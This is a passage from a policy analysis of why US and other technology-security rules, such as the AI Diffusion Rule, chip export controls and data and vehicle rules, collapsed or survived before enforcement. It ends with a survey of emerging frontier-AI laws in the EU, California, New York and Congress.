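A change of party cannot explain most of the collapses. Nine of the measures that collapsed were formally binding: the American key-recovery condition, Diffusion Rule and Affiliates Rule, Indonesia's and Vietnam's storage duties, China's wireless standard, the EU's high-risk duties, Britain's age checks and Colorado's AI Act. Only two of them, the Diffusion Rule and Indonesia's storage duty, ended after a different party had taken over the presidency, and Indonesia's new president had been in office for five years by then. The Clinton administration introduced the key-recovery condition and dropped it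 two years later, and the second Trump administration suspended its own Affiliates Rule after about six weeks.

A change of party could still make collapse more likely, so this does not refute the research on party change. But a rule can also lose its backing while the same people remain in office, because officials in one administration may disagree about what the rule is for.

One example is the Diffusion Rule's draft replacement, which Commerce sent to other agencies in February 2026 and withdrew in March. Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reports that Commerce had considered requiring security guarantees or investment in American data centres for exports of 200,000 chips or more. A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration about how to lead in AI while protecting national security.

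By November the disagreement was public. It centred on Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over its purchases of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed has denied illegally exporting the chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put the company on an export control list, but that Commerce "has the pen". Associated Press' *Bessent blames Lutnick’s U.S. Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips* (2026) calls his remarks an unusually public rebuke.

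Caputo and Curi (2026) report in *Scoop* that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, and that Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler resisted. Lutnick reportedly warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. After Trump decided on 5 November, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back". The account relies on six unnamed sources, and those it quotes are critical of Lutnick. Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, but did not immediately comment on the other allegations.

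The later rule on remote access to chips supports the broad outline of this account, since BIS credited the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its own press release. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, took that wording to mean that Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line", according to *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026).

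### Whether disagreement is a cause of its own

A sceptic could say that the disagreement in the cabinet was mostly the result of outside pressure, through lobbying and diplomacy. Lutnick reportedly feared a trade war, which fits the argument that foreign governments bring rules down. Caputo and Curi also write that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had largely persuaded both Trump and Lutnick that selling less powerful chips to China was good for national security.

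But control over the drafting seems to have mattered too. Nvidia, China and the departments that wanted tighter controls had the same interests in May as in November. Restrictions stalled while Commerce was in charge, but a rule appeared within days of the 5 November meeting, once the Treasury and the National Security Council were directing it. The comparison is imperfect because a spying scandal over Megaspeed, which led to Huang's resignation on 12 November, had broken in the meantime and made inaction much more embarrassing.

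The departments' positions can also change. A year earlier, Bessent had announced the delay to the Affiliates Rule after trade talks with China, as the lawyer Faith Dibble recorded. Officials in a department that backs a rule can come to oppose it when they need something else from the negotiation.

This leaves the November 2026 rule with uncertain support. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But Waldvogel and colleagues report that hours after the White House ordered the crackdown, Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides" and would "make a decision". According to Wang's *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (2026), the rule also gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. Lutnick, who reportedly resisted tighter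 controls, will therefore have much of the say over how strictly they apply.

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. The committee is one of the two that the President must notify before BIS changes the rule again.

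## The view that the rules were right to fall

On this view, many collapses are corrections of mistakes that governments discover in the months before enforcement. Commerce called the Diffusion Rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" in its May 2025 announcement, which GAO later examined. Foreign pressure, lobbying, overstretched officials and feuding departments can explain why a government gave up a rule, but they don't show that it was wrong to do so.

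People study a rule most closely when they expect to have to obey it. Blaze found the flaw in the Clipper chip after NIST had approved the design as a standard. Oracle pointed out the FedRAMP problem about three weeks after BIS published the Diffusion Rule.

ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), a response to a draft of the rule, raised another practical problem. If a country's cap were 25,000 chips and three American companies each applied to ship 10,000, BIS could approve only two of the orders in full. Officials would then be deciding which company lost a customer.

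Dropping a bad rule early also saves money, because a data centre operator that has rebuilt its security and contracts to comply can't recover what it spent if the government later repeals the rule.

### When buyers can get the same thing elsewhere

Some controls fail however well officials draft them, because foreign companies already sell an equivalent product. Export lawyers call this foreign availability. The argument against such a control runs as follows:

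1. Suppliers outside the control make a product that is good enough for the buyers' purposes.
2. They can make enough of it and are willing to sell it.
3. Buyers can switch to it without great cost or delay.
4. The government imposing the control can't stop those suppliers, or persuade their own governments to.
5. The control therefore keeps the technology from nobody and only moves sales from domestic companies to foreign ones.
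6. Those sales pay for the foreign companies' research, so the control also weakens the country that imposed it.

The first four premises must all be true at once. For example, if foreign suppliers make a good product but very little of it, the control still denies most buyers something. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, older American controls on radar equipment and aircraft engines worked for a time because American firms were the leading producers.

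For encryption software, all four premises held reasonably well by 1998. Strong foreign programs existed, anyone could copy them at almost no cost, and a business could install one quickly. European governments had also declined to adopt key recovery.

AI chips are harder to replace. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), a paper for the think tank CSIS, puts Huawei's 910B chip at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best. Researchers could identify the hardware used for 263 AI models, and only two of those models had used Huawei's chips.

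In January 2025, ITIF had already argued that a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. That is true up to a point, but it makes the second premise harder to satisfy. Harithas cites a projection that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips by the end of 2025. At 400 trillion operations each, they would equal

1,800,000 × 400 ÷ 990 ≈ 730,000 H100s

If China had exported all of its chips, it could have matched the Diffusion Rule's caps for about 15 of the roughly 120 capped countries. The real figure would be higher because the 910C is faster, but Harithas expected China to keep most of them.

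American policy towards China also affects how many chips China can spare. CNAS (2026), a think tank, estimated that the January 2026 rule on H200s could let China buy computing power equal to 2.3 million of them, roughly twice what Chinese factories would make that year. According to CFR's *New AI Chip Export Policy*, Chinese companies would then need fewer Chinese chips at home and could put the spare ones in data centres abroad. But FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Beijing ordered state-funded data centres to stop buying or using foreign AI chips, which should increase demand for Chinese ones at home.

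Switching suppliers is also slower than it was with encryption, because customers have built their software around Nvidia's tools. Washington has some power over the foreign supply as well. According to Kharon, on the day BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it warned companies that even storing or servicing Huawei's Ascend chips was presumptively illegal, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without permission.

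Smuggling is further evidence against foreign availability. Chinese buyers would have little reason to pay smugglers for Nvidia chips if they could buy enough equivalent ones at home.

The argument that had held for encryption software therefore did not hold for AI chips in 2025. The critics had a better case about the future, because a control can encourage other countries to build the supply that would later make the control ineffective. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that countries such as Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates would invest in alternatives and form closer technology ties with China.

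Chip factories take years to build, so much of the case for a rule depends on how much a few years' lead matters. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2028 might accept losing the market in 2035, while someone who expects slower progress would see the same rule as giving up a lasting advantage for a brief one.

### The analysts' case for and against the Diffusion Rule

Analysts also disagreed about how much the caps would matter. SemiAnalysis had found that most AI data centre capacity was in the United States and the eighteen allied countries. Harithas adds that nine of the eighteen planned more than a gigawatt of capacity each, but only four of the capped countries did. A defender of the rule could conclude that it would not affect most construction.

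Harithas thought this understated the harm to a few countries. Malaysia's data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027, and India had about three gigawatts planned. Australia would probably have gained some of the business they lost. But some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia stood to benefit, because the rule would let them buy small quantities of advanced chips without the licence they had previously needed.

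He doubted that Huawei could replace Nvidia in the short term. He was more worried that capped countries would together develop less advanced AI technologies that did not depend on Washington. They might also turn to open-weight models, which the rule exempted and in which Chinese companies were leading.

Some critics overstated how tight the limits were. The Brookings article describes a few approved American companies rationing chips to about 150 countries, but it leaves out the small orders and country caps that would have let buyers get chips without those companies. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* compares the 0.2 gigawatts that a national authorisation would have allowed in 2027 with a forecast 68 gigawatts of extra demand worldwide. But the 0.2 gigawatts was the limit for one company in one country, and many companies could have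 held authorisations.

By contrast, CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) endorsed the rule's security aims and called computing power America's most defensible advantage. It warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling.

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that controlling only the known smuggling routes would move the smuggling elsewhere. After the United States restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, smuggling appeared in South-East Asia, and new controls there might push it to India or Latin America.

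| Source | What to do with the rule | What it preferred |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Withdraw it | Controls on the largest clusters, of 100,000 to 400,000 chips, instead of national totals |
| Brookings | Shelve it | A fresh start by the new administration |
| CNAS | Keep its aims | Limits on countries that could overtake the United States, such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and a design that officials could enforce |
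| Carnegie Endowment | Keep the tiers and revise them | More favoured countries, a larger cap for India, no 7% limit, and about 300 H100s a year without a licence instead of 1,700 |

ITIF's proposal has the advantage that officials can sometimes see such large sites in satellite images. But a control on giant clusters would miss chips that smugglers divert in small lots.

Carnegie's proposals would have corrected BIS's mistakes while keeping the country tiers. The critics had good evidence that the rule needed changing, but much weaker evidence that the United States was better off with nothing in its place.

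### Smuggling before and after May 2025

Chips were reaching China illegally before BIS dropped the rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes how chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reached Huawei, and says the case showed how Chinese firms can use shell companies and intermediary designers to evade restrictions. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips. According to court documents, the smugglers exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025.

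The Texas case supports the rule's critics, since existing law already banned those exports and a cap on sales to Poland would not have stopped them.

Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, fits the defenders' case better. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The deals were worth about ten times a country's whole three-year cap. A buyer that large would have needed BIS's approval as a data centre operator, and the vetting might have exposed any Chinese connection. But the rule could have affected only chips shipped after May 2025, and Megaspeed denies exporting any chips illegally.

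### Could Chinese-owned companies abroad buy chips without a licence?

Dropping the Diffusion Rule also cast doubt on an older control. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains how this happened:

1. From November 2023, exporters needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself was in a country such as Malaysia.
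2. In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a different section of the regulations, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement.
3. In May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

Exporters then had to work out whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the older requirement for the most powerful chips. The requirement for weaker chips was not in doubt, because it had stayed where it was.

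On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo called "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS issued the guidance. In it, BIS said the 2023 requirement still applied and only the Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements" had gone unenforced.

The documents can be read either way. GAO had decided on 12 May 2026 that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, which supports BIS's position that exporters still needed a licence. But GAO also described the 2025 announcement as a "blanket non-enforcement policy" towards the rule, and the rule's text now contained the older requirement. A company that read the announcement the same way had some reason to think BIS would not enforce that requirement. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that Trump administration officials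 disagreed about whether their policy had left a gap.

Nobody has established how many chips Chinese-owned companies bought during that year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says only that the number is unclear, while Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* relays a claim of hundreds of thousands. The Tom's Hardware article also suggests that the gap could explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. But Malaysia was already expecting enormous growth in data centres, so much of the increase could have been ordinary business.

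Honest companies had trouble too. GAO noticed that Commerce wrote that it had "announced" a repeal in the web version of its announcement, but "initiated" one in the PDF. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. Some exporters might have turned down lawful sales out of caution while bolder competitors went ahead with sales that were legally doubtful.

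Even if BIS was right to drop the Diffusion Rule, it did so badly, because it could have avoided much of this confusion by restoring the 2023 wording at the same time.

### Which mistake is worse?

A government deciding whether to drop a rule can make two mistakes: enforcing a bad rule or dropping a good one. Let p be the chance that the rule is bad, B the cost of enforcing it if it is bad, and G the cost of dropping it if it is good. Dropping the rule makes sense when

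p × B > (1 − p) × G

If dropping a good rule and keeping a bad one do equal harm, the government should drop a rule once it is more than 50% sure that the rule is bad. If dropping a good rule does three times as much harm, the government should wait until it is more than 75% sure. In that second case, officials who notice only a third of the harm from dropping a good rule would treat the two mistakes as equal and drop some rules they should have kept.

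Officials are likely to make that error with export controls because companies report the sales they lose, but smuggling is hidden. If a Chinese developer trains a better model on diverted chips, outsiders may not know which chips it used or whether it could have trained the model without them. The officials who dropped the rule also have little reason to look for evidence that they were wrong.

Some costs of a bad rule are also hidden. A start-up in Brazil that never gets its chips appears in nobody's accounts, and a customer who moves to a Chinese supplier may not explain why. Defenders of a rule can also exploit the lack of evidence, since nobody can disprove a high guess about the amount of smuggling.

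The harm from imposing a bad rule or dropping a good one can be hard to undo. A customer who has rebuilt its systems around another supplier may not return when the United States repeals a bad rule. A government that drops a good rule can restore it later, but can't easily recover the chips sold in the meantime. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS told bona fide data centre operators that they could keep using the chips they already had until further notice. It also pointed companies to its procedure for voluntarily reporting violations, which reveals only the sales that companies choose to admit.

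## Testing the explanations against rules that survived

All five explanations fit some of the rules that collapsed. To test them fairly, we also need to examine rules that lasted and state what each explanation predicts, so that the evidence can count against it.

- If resistance from friendly governments brings rules down, rules that burden those governments or their companies should fall more often than others. Rules that burden allies and still last for years would count against this.
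- If the cost to industry brings them down, the rules most expensive to a few well-organised companies should fall most often, and those companies should get most of the relief. Costly rules that last would count against this.
- If governments can't carry out what they publish, unready authorities should postpone rules and then enforce them once they are ready. A rule that falls although the authority was ready would count against this, as would one that stays unenforced after the authority gets the money and staff.
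- If the foundations are weak, rules that rest on one president's decision should fall when the other party takes over, and rules with broad support should last.
- If the rules were mistakes, experts with no stake in them should find serious faults in those that fell and fewer in those that lasted. The replacements should also fix the faults.

### Four rules published within nine days

Between 8 and 16 January 2025, the Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule and three other national security rules on technology. The Trump administration kept the other three. All four rules were published late in Biden's term and then passed to a president of the other party, so those two factors alone can't explain why the Diffusion Rule was dropped.

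The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data limits what Americans may sell or show to six countries (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and to people and companies tied to them. It covers large collections, such as the genomes of more than 100 Americans, the locations of more than 1,000 devices or the health records of more than 10,000 people. Companies may not sell such data to a Chinese buyer, but they may give a Chinese supplier or employee access to most kinds of it if they meet federal security requirements. According to the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), officials consulted the public twice in 2024 before issuing the final rule.

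The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, and its requirements to conduct audits and check business partners followed in October. The Department of Justice said that for the first 90 days it would not prioritise civil cases against anyone making good-faith efforts to comply, but would pursue "egregious, willful violations". By August 2026 the law firm White & Case (2026) had told clients that every part of the rule had been in effect since October 2025.

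The law firm's description is accurate, but the department has done little with the rule. Licata (2026), a former Justice Department official who helped run the programme, writes in *Closing the Front Door* that it has "largely remained inert" since April 2025. The administration requested no money for it in the fiscal 2027 budget, although the department had estimated that it needed only about $15 million a year. Companies were still waiting for licences and formal advice, and the department had yet to bring its first civil case. Licata wants Congress to fund the programme, so he has a reason to stress its neglect, and officials did update their published answers to common questions in September 2025 (Department of Justice, *Data Security*). Even so, the lack of a funding request is strong evidence for his account.

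The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles targets China and Russia. It bans most of their software for automated driving and for connecting cars to outside networks, along with the connection hardware. Carmakers with strong enough ties to either country may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even cars they build there, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The software and carmaker bans start with model year 2027, and the hardware ban with model year 2030.

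Carmakers won several concessions before BIS published the final version. *Biden Administration Bans "Nearly All" Chinese Vehicles*, an article by NAM, the main American manufacturers' association, says that BIS limited the rule to passenger vehicles and exempted technology developed before 17 March 2026, provided nobody substantially modified it later. BIS relied on the long lead time and on case-by-case permission to sell cars that the rule would otherwise ban, rather than announcing a lenient first phase like the Justice Department's. DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026) says BIS aims to decide requests for permission within 90 days. Carmakers must certify compliance at least 60 days before first importing or selling a model year containing the covered software.

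The rule has caused trouble. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) describes Ford asking for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, whose software Ford's engineers develop in the United States but install in China. Volvo Cars, a Swedish company with a Chinese majority owner, obtained permission in May 2026. Yet Congress has been moving to strengthen the restrictions. Vimal's *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (2026) reports that members of both parties agreed in December on a bill that would phase in wider bans from January 2027.

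The foundry due diligence rule is the one most closely related to the Diffusion Rule. It covers foundries, which make chips that other companies design, and targets the route by which TSMC's chips reached Huawei. If a designer that BIS does not trust orders an advanced chip, the foundry must now presume that the chip is a restricted data centre chip. The foundry can overcome this presumption, for example by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* notes that the rule also covers companies that package and test chips.

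Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) gives the rule's effective date as 16 January 2025 and its compliance date as 31 January, eleven days after the change of president. BIS made compliance easier at first by treating most designers based in Taiwan and allied countries as trusted until April 2026, without vetting each one. The rule is still in force, and BIS tightened it in November 2026. 이's news article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) reports fears that the change will hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies.

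### What set the Diffusion Rule apart

The three surviving rules differ most clearly from the Diffusion Rule in their targets. They target named adversaries or, in the foundry rule's case, a known route into China. The Diffusion Rule limited sales to more than a hundred countries that Washington did not consider adversaries. CSIS described the Diffusion Rule and the foundry rule as working "in tandem" to keep advanced computing from China, so the new administration kept the goal and rejected one of the methods.

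A narrower target also gave fewer allied governments reason to object, though some had something at stake. When Pirelli, an Italian tyre maker with a large Chinese shareholder, warned that the American vehicle rule might block one of its products, Italy responded by limiting the number of directors the shareholder could appoint. The rule affected Italy through a single company, whereas the Diffusion Rule gave whole countries a lower rank.

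It also matters which American companies lost money. The Diffusion Rule limited the foreign growth of Nvidia, Oracle and other very large companies. The vehicle rule affects only a few models already on sale. It protects American carmakers from Chinese competition at home, so some companies that bear its costs also benefit.

Another possible difference is that the surviving rules relied more on existing measures. The foundry rule helps BIS enforce chip controls that companies already had to follow. The data and vehicle rules rely on a national emergency that Trump declared in 2019, which may have made it easier for his officials to keep them. But the Justice Department said that no existing law or rule did what its data rule would do, so existing duties can't be the whole explanation.

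Public consultation distinguishes the surviving rules from the Diffusion Rule less clearly. The data and vehicle rules went through consultation, but BIS issued the foundry rule directly as an interim final rule, as it did the Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule received only 15 comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), compared with 67 for the Diffusion Rule.

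Of the four rules, only the Diffusion Rule collapsed, so any feature unique to it fits the outcome perfectly. No other rule had country caps, ranked allies or restricted a major American export to most of the world. The Diffusion Rule had all three features because BIS chose to control the whole world's supply. The comparison therefore weakens the argument that a change of party caused the collapse, but it can't separate the effect of foreign resistance from that of industry pressure.

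### Is it enough to close the gap?

A government that fears lobbying between publication and compliance could put a rule into effect immediately. BIS nearly did this on 7 October 2022, when it released its first broad controls on selling advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. Some parts took effect that day, others on 12 October and the rest on 21 October.

These controls were expensive. Lam Research, an American maker of chip-making machines, expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023, more than a tenth of its annual sales. They also burdened allies, since Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan had factories in China. BIS gave those companies temporary exemptions. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the main rival machine makers, introduced controls of their own in 2023, which made it harder for Chinese buyers to switch suppliers.

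Presidents of both parties have enforced the controls, with some changes. Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* reports that BIS relaxed them in January 2026 for chips such as the H200, in an arrangement that gives the US government a 25% cut. This weakened one part of a rule that officials had already enforced for more than three years, so it is not a collapse before enforcement.

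The Affiliates Rule also took effect immediately and had bipartisan support, but it lasted only six weeks. China could restrict its rare earth exports within days, so it didn't need a long gap between publication and enforcement to organise opposition.

China already dominated rare earth refining in 2022, so its leverage alone doesn't explain the different outcomes. By 2025, however, the two governments were in a trade war and already exchanging concessions, so they could readily trade one restriction for another. Closing the gap between publication and enforcement may protect a rule from companies that need time to lobby, but it does little to protect the rule from a government with concessions to offer.

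A long gap isn't fatal either. Carmakers had well over a year before the vehicle rule's software ban, and the rule survived.

### The cases side by side

The table compares five rules that survived with six that collapsed. It includes India's order on payment data, which the Reserve Bank enforced against foreign card companies. It leaves out Indonesia's and Vietnam's storage duties and China's wireless standard, because the evidence on several of the factors is too limited.

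| Rule | Outcome | Burden on allies or partners | Cost to firms | Authority ready | Support across parties | Substitute abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 2022 | Survived | Yes | High | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| US foundry rule | Survived | Yes | Moderate | Mostly | Unclear | Few |
| US vehicle rule | Survived so far | Some | Moderate | Partly | Yes | Not applicable |
| US data rule | Survived on paper | Little | Moderate | No | Yes | Partly |
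| India's payment order | Survived | Yes | High | Yes | Unclear | Not applicable |
| US key-recovery condition | Collapsed | Yes | High | No | No | Yes |
| US Diffusion Rule | Collapsed | Yes | High | No | No | Few |
| US Affiliates Rule | Collapsed | Little | High | Mostly | Yes | Varied |
| EU high-risk duties | Collapsed (postponed) | Unclear | High | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| British age checks | Collapsed | No | Low | No | Yes | Not applicable |
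| Colorado's AI Act | Collapsed | No | Moderate | Unclear | Weak | Not applicable |

A factor is necessary for collapse if no rule collapsed without it, and sufficient if every rule that had it collapsed.

Burdening allies is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to collapse. The 2022 chip controls and India's payment order burdened friendly countries and survived, while the British age checks and Colorado's Act collapsed without doing so. The same is true of high costs for companies. The chip controls and the payment order survived despite being expensive for powerful companies, and the British scheme collapsed even though the largest pornography company had built an age-check product to sell to other sites.

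On this coding, an agency's unreadiness is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to collapse. The Justice Department wasn't ready to run its data rule, but the rule is still law. The Affiliates Rule made exporters do most of the checking, and a shortage of officials played no visible part in its suspension.

The other two factors are harder to judge. Weak cross-party support isn't necessary for a rule to collapse, since the Affiliates Rule, the EU's duties and the British age checks all had broad support and still collapsed. But all three rules known to lack broad support also collapsed, so weak support might be sufficient. A substitute abroad isn't necessary either, because the Diffusion Rule fell without a good one. Only one clear case, the key-recovery condition, bears on whether a substitute is sufficient.

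### How much depends on the coding

Eleven cases are very few for five factors. Even if each factor were only a yes or no, there would be 2^5 = 32 possible combinations, so at least 21 would have no case. The table does not show, for example, what happens to a cheap rule with weak political support that an authority is ready to enforce.

Reclassifying one rule can also change a conclusion. A rule that a government never enforces counts as a collapse, and if Licata is right, the data rule is close to that. If it moves to the collapsed group, every rule with an authority that wasn't ready to enforce it has collapsed. The view that governments can't carry out what they publish would then go from looking refuted to looking like one of the best supported.

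Evidence supports both sides of that choice. Licata writes that companies are spending heavily to comply, so the rule does affect behaviour. He also cites 33 data brokers that told California they had sold data to, or shared it with, "foreign actors" in 2025, a category that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Those reports don't prove that anyone broke the rule, because they cover the whole year, including the months before it took effect, and some sales may have been too small for it to cover.

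Bipartisan support is hard to code without circular reasoning. If the evidence that Republicans supported a Biden rule is that Trump kept it, that support can't explain why he kept it. The table lists the data and vehicle rules as supported because of Trump's 2019 emergency declaration, and the foundry rule as unclear because it lacks similar earlier evidence.

Some outcomes may also change. The vehicle rule's hardware ban has not yet taken effect, and researchers at the Rhodium Group, quoted by AsiaOne, expect it to be harder for carmakers than the software ban. If BIS postpones the hardware ban in 2029, the rule will count as a partial collapse instead of a survivor. The bill before Congress makes a postponement less likely. But Yu (2026), in *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*, points out that the ownership limits in proposed legislation could affect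 carmakers based outside China, which would give allied governments more reason to object.

### Where the explanations really disagree

Much of the disagreement between these explanations is about emphasis, because a rule can be badly designed, costly and unpopular with allies at once. But they predict different evidence on a few points.

Allies and American companies both objected to the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and both got their way in May, so the timing of their public statements can't show which group had more influence. Commerce's emails, meeting records and drafts from those months could show whether officials had decided to drop the rule before they turned to the diplomatic argument. The public cannot request White House records from this presidency until five years after it ends, which means January 2034 if Trump serves his full term. A quicker test would be to compare two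 similar rules, one that hurts allies but not American companies and one that does the reverse. The November 2026 chip rule is a rough example of the first kind because it exempts American-owned buyers. If Washington relaxes it for Malaysia while American companies stay silent, the case for allied influence will be stronger.

Officials may have weakened a rule because critics found real mistakes in it or because companies lobbied them. If they were correcting mistakes, they should have removed the faulty parts and kept the parts that independent critics accepted. If they were giving in to pressure, more influential companies should have won more relief, even where their arguments were weak. The best test would be to compare two rules with the same technical flaw, one affecting large companies and the other affecting people with no lobbyists.

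The data rule offers an unusually easy way to test whether governments are unable or unwilling to enforce their rules. If Congress provides the $15 million and the Justice Department hires the staff but still issues no licences and brings no cases, lack of capacity was not the main obstacle. The EU's high-risk duties may provide another test, since a second postponement after the standards are finished would be much harder to blame on unreadiness.

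**Does writing a rule into law help it survive?** American limits on investing in sensitive Chinese technology began, like the data rule, with an executive order and regulations that the next administration kept. In December 2025 Congress wrote the investment programme into law and authorised $150 million a year for two years, about ten times what the Justice Department wanted for the data rule. If the investment programme lasts under the next president, who takes office in January 2029, and the data rule doesn't, that would be some evidence that a statute protects a rule. But the larger budget could also explain the difference, as could political support, since Congress may have chosen the investment programme because it was already more popular. The best evidence would come from two equally popular and equally funded rules, only one of which Congress had made law.

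The Affiliates Rule may have been a security measure that Washington reluctantly traded away, or officials may have issued it partly to have something to trade. Internal records from before 29 September 2025 could settle this. Whether the rule returns when the suspension ends on 10 January 2027 will be weaker evidence, because the government could bring it back either for security or as a bargaining chip.

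## What would make rules for frontier AI last

Governments have begun to regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of these rules are too new to have either lasted or collapsed, so legislators can still use lessons from the earlier cases to strengthen them.

### Rules in force or about to start

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies that offer such models in the EU must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for obeying copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of those models must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

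For the first year, nobody could fine a developer for breaking these duties. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained powers to demand information, evaluate models and require changes. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Parliament notes that the Commission has not requested harmonised standards for these duties. It offers a code of practice instead, but the code doesn't carry the same legal presumption of compliance.

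California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

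New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, brought the text close to SB 53, and set the law to take effect on 1 January 2027. New York kept some additions of its own, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

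Illinois has passed a law too. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The federal proposals

Congress has not yet passed a law on the safety of frontier models. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit new models for a voluntary 30-day review. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, welcomed it in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same week, they released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act.

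Under the bipartisan federal draft, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, and breaking the draft's safety requirements could cost them up to $1 million a day. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the head of one safety group calls this a "generational mistake". *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) considers the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but argues that overriding so many state laws would make it do more harm than good.

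On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft. It is before two House committees. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The Senate is working on stronger rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that negotiators want developers to have a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of September, the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

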